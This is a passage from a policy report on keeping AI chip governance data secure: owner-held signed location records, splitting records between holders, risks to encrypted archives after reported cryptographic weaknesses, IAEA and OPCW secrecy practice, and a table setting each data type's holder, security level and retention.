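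The chip's owner could store the history instead. After each check, the landmark would sign a record of the result and send it to the owner, keeping only a 32-byte fingerprint. Investigators who later needed the record could ask the owner for it and check it against the fingerprint. The owner couldn't alter the record without changing its fingerprint, and claiming to have lost it would give investigators a reason to visit. The recipient would still keep records of failed checks itself, since those are the records a smuggler would most want to lose.

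Companies should also be able to see who has looked at their data. A log of every search would let a cloud company notice that an official with no role in export control had opened its customer list. But sharing the log immediately could tip off a smuggler, so the recipient might withhold it from the company until an investigation ends and meanwhile show it to an independent inspector.

A duty to report breaches is worth little without good detection. If the law gave BIS 72 hours to notify companies after discovering a theft, those 72 hours would have started four days late in the 2025 test. Quick notice still helps once the recipient knows of a breach, because a company could change its guards' schedules, move a secret project or watch for attacks on a site whose address had leaked. The rule should require notice even when the recipient isn't sure that the intruder copied anything.

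Limits on reuse address misuse by the recipient itself. US export filings are a partial precedent. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* makes them confidential and restricts them to official purposes, but those purposes include statistics and export control, and several agencies use the filings. A chip rule could be narrower, letting agencies use location data only to investigate diversion and requiring a court order for any other use. A chip maker that receives telemetry for governance should have to keep it from its sales staff, who could use it to judge how badly a customer needs more chips.

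### Splitting the record between recipients

The landmark operator doesn't need to know who owns a chip. It could store replies under code numbers, and a second body could hold the list linking each code to a serial number, owner and site. A thief who stole the operator's records would learn that chip 48213 was near Singapore but not who owned it. The split is imperfect because the operator also sees network addresses, which may identify a data center. The operator would have to delete these addresses soon after each check.

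With a little arithmetic, two recipients can even count chips without either of them knowing how many any company has. The company picks a random number *r* below one million and sends it to the first recipient. If the company has *x* chips, it sends the second recipient

*x* − *r*, plus one million if the result is negative

Each number looks random by itself. Suppose three companies have 20,000, 35,000 and 5,000 chips and send the following:

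| Company's chips | First recipient gets | Second recipient gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 612,000 | 408,000 |
| 35,000 | 48,000 | 987,000 |
| 5,000 | 903,000 | 102,000 |
| Total | 1,563,000 | 1,497,000 |

The two totals add up to 3,060,000. Dropping the whole millions leaves 60,000, the correct number of chips. The recipients can publish this total without revealing any company's share, as long as they don't compare individual entries. The method works only if companies report honestly, so the government would still need signed replies from the chips or occasional audits to check *x*.

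Splitting data between two holders protects it better from thieves than from the government. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Secretary of Commerce require or subpoena records from anyone subject to its rules, so BIS could demand both halves and join them. If Congress wants the split to limit the government too, it has to write that limit into law. Under such a law, an investigator with evidence against one company could still get that company's entries, but no agency could assemble the whole record.

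### Encrypted records that thieves have already copied

Encryption protects a stolen record only until someone can break it. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) reports that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the public faced no immediate threat. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

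A spy service can copy encrypted files now and wait until it can read them. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. Records are in danger if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how many years they must stay secret, *y* is how long the recipient needs to switch to new encryption, and *z* is how long attackers need to break the old kind. If a chip's location stays sensitive for five years and the switch takes two, encryption that lasts only six years is not enough.

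The announcement makes *z* harder to estimate. Databases usually encrypt their contents with one kind of algorithm and often protect or exchange the keys with another, and a weakness in either could expose the files. The companies named no algorithms, so most recipients can't tell whether their archives are affected. They can still list the algorithms that protect each database, backup and connection, and replace the old ones first where the data will stay sensitive longest.

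Re-encrypting the files doesn't protect copies that a thief already has, but deleting old records before a break-in keeps the thief from getting them. This makes the case for short retention stronger than it was before December. A government that starts a chip record in 2027 can use the newer standards from the first day.

### How nuclear and chemical inspectors handle secrets

International inspectors have collected sensitive information from companies for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn at work, and its standard inspection agreement, from the early 1970s, requires the agency to request only the information it needs. A state can also keep especially sensitive plant designs on its own premises, where inspectors can return to read them.

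The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has more detailed rules, partly because its inspectors visit private chemical plants. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The OPCW must store information in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant it came from, as far as its work allows. A special commission can consider disputes between a state and the organization over leaks.

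The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* section on the chemical weapons treaty also shields companies' confidential business information from freedom-of-information requests, with some exceptions, including one concerning OPCW staff. The Code of Federal Regulations separately provides for passing such information to the OPCW. Companies therefore know in advance that their confidential information may be sent abroad under the treaty.

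These rules haven't stopped spies from targeting the OPCW. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers next to its headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in their car for breaking into the organization's wireless network. Secrecy agreements don't stop outsiders, and an inspectorate for AI chips would be at least as attractive a target.

The IAEA's practice of reading sensitive designs on site would suit training logs in sealed storage well, because an inspector could study them without taking a copy away. Reading on site would be too slow for location checks, which need answers from thousands of sites. The OPCW's practice of removing plants' identities is a better model for those checks, with the list of names kept in a separate system.

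### Matching the data to the recipient

No law or published standard yet specifies what protection each recipient needs for each kind of governance data. The table is an inference from the attackers, breaches and practices described above, and regulators could reasonably choose different limits. It uses RAND's levels to describe attackers because a NIST or ISO standard alone doesn't specify how capable an attacker the recipient must stop.

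| Data | Who should hold it | Security the holder should meet | When to delete it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful location replies | Landmark operator, under code numbers | SP 800-171 with outside assessment; RAND level 3 | After 30 days, except the date of the last success |
| List linking codes to chips, owners and sites | A separate body | High-impact controls from SP 800-53, yearly attack tests; RAND level 4 | When the chip is verifiably scrapped |
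| Failed checks and suspected diversion | BIS | Same as for the list of owners, with logs of every search | After the case closes and any appeal ends |
| Names of customers who rent chips | Cloud company; BIS gets individual names for a stated reason | SOC 2 Type 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 at the company; RAND level 4 for copies at BIS | At BIS, when the inquiry ends |
| Power, temperature and utilization readings | Data center operator; outsiders get only rounded or pooled figures | RAND level 3 for detailed readings, with no access for sales staff | Within days, unless needed to investigate a fault |
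| Usage totals and yes-or-no results | Regulator | High-impact controls from SP 800-53; RAND level 4 if they cover many developers | After the period for challenging the result |
| Detailed training logs | Developer, in sealed storage on site | RAND level 4 or better, no outside connection, inspection only on site | When the agreed period for investigations ends |
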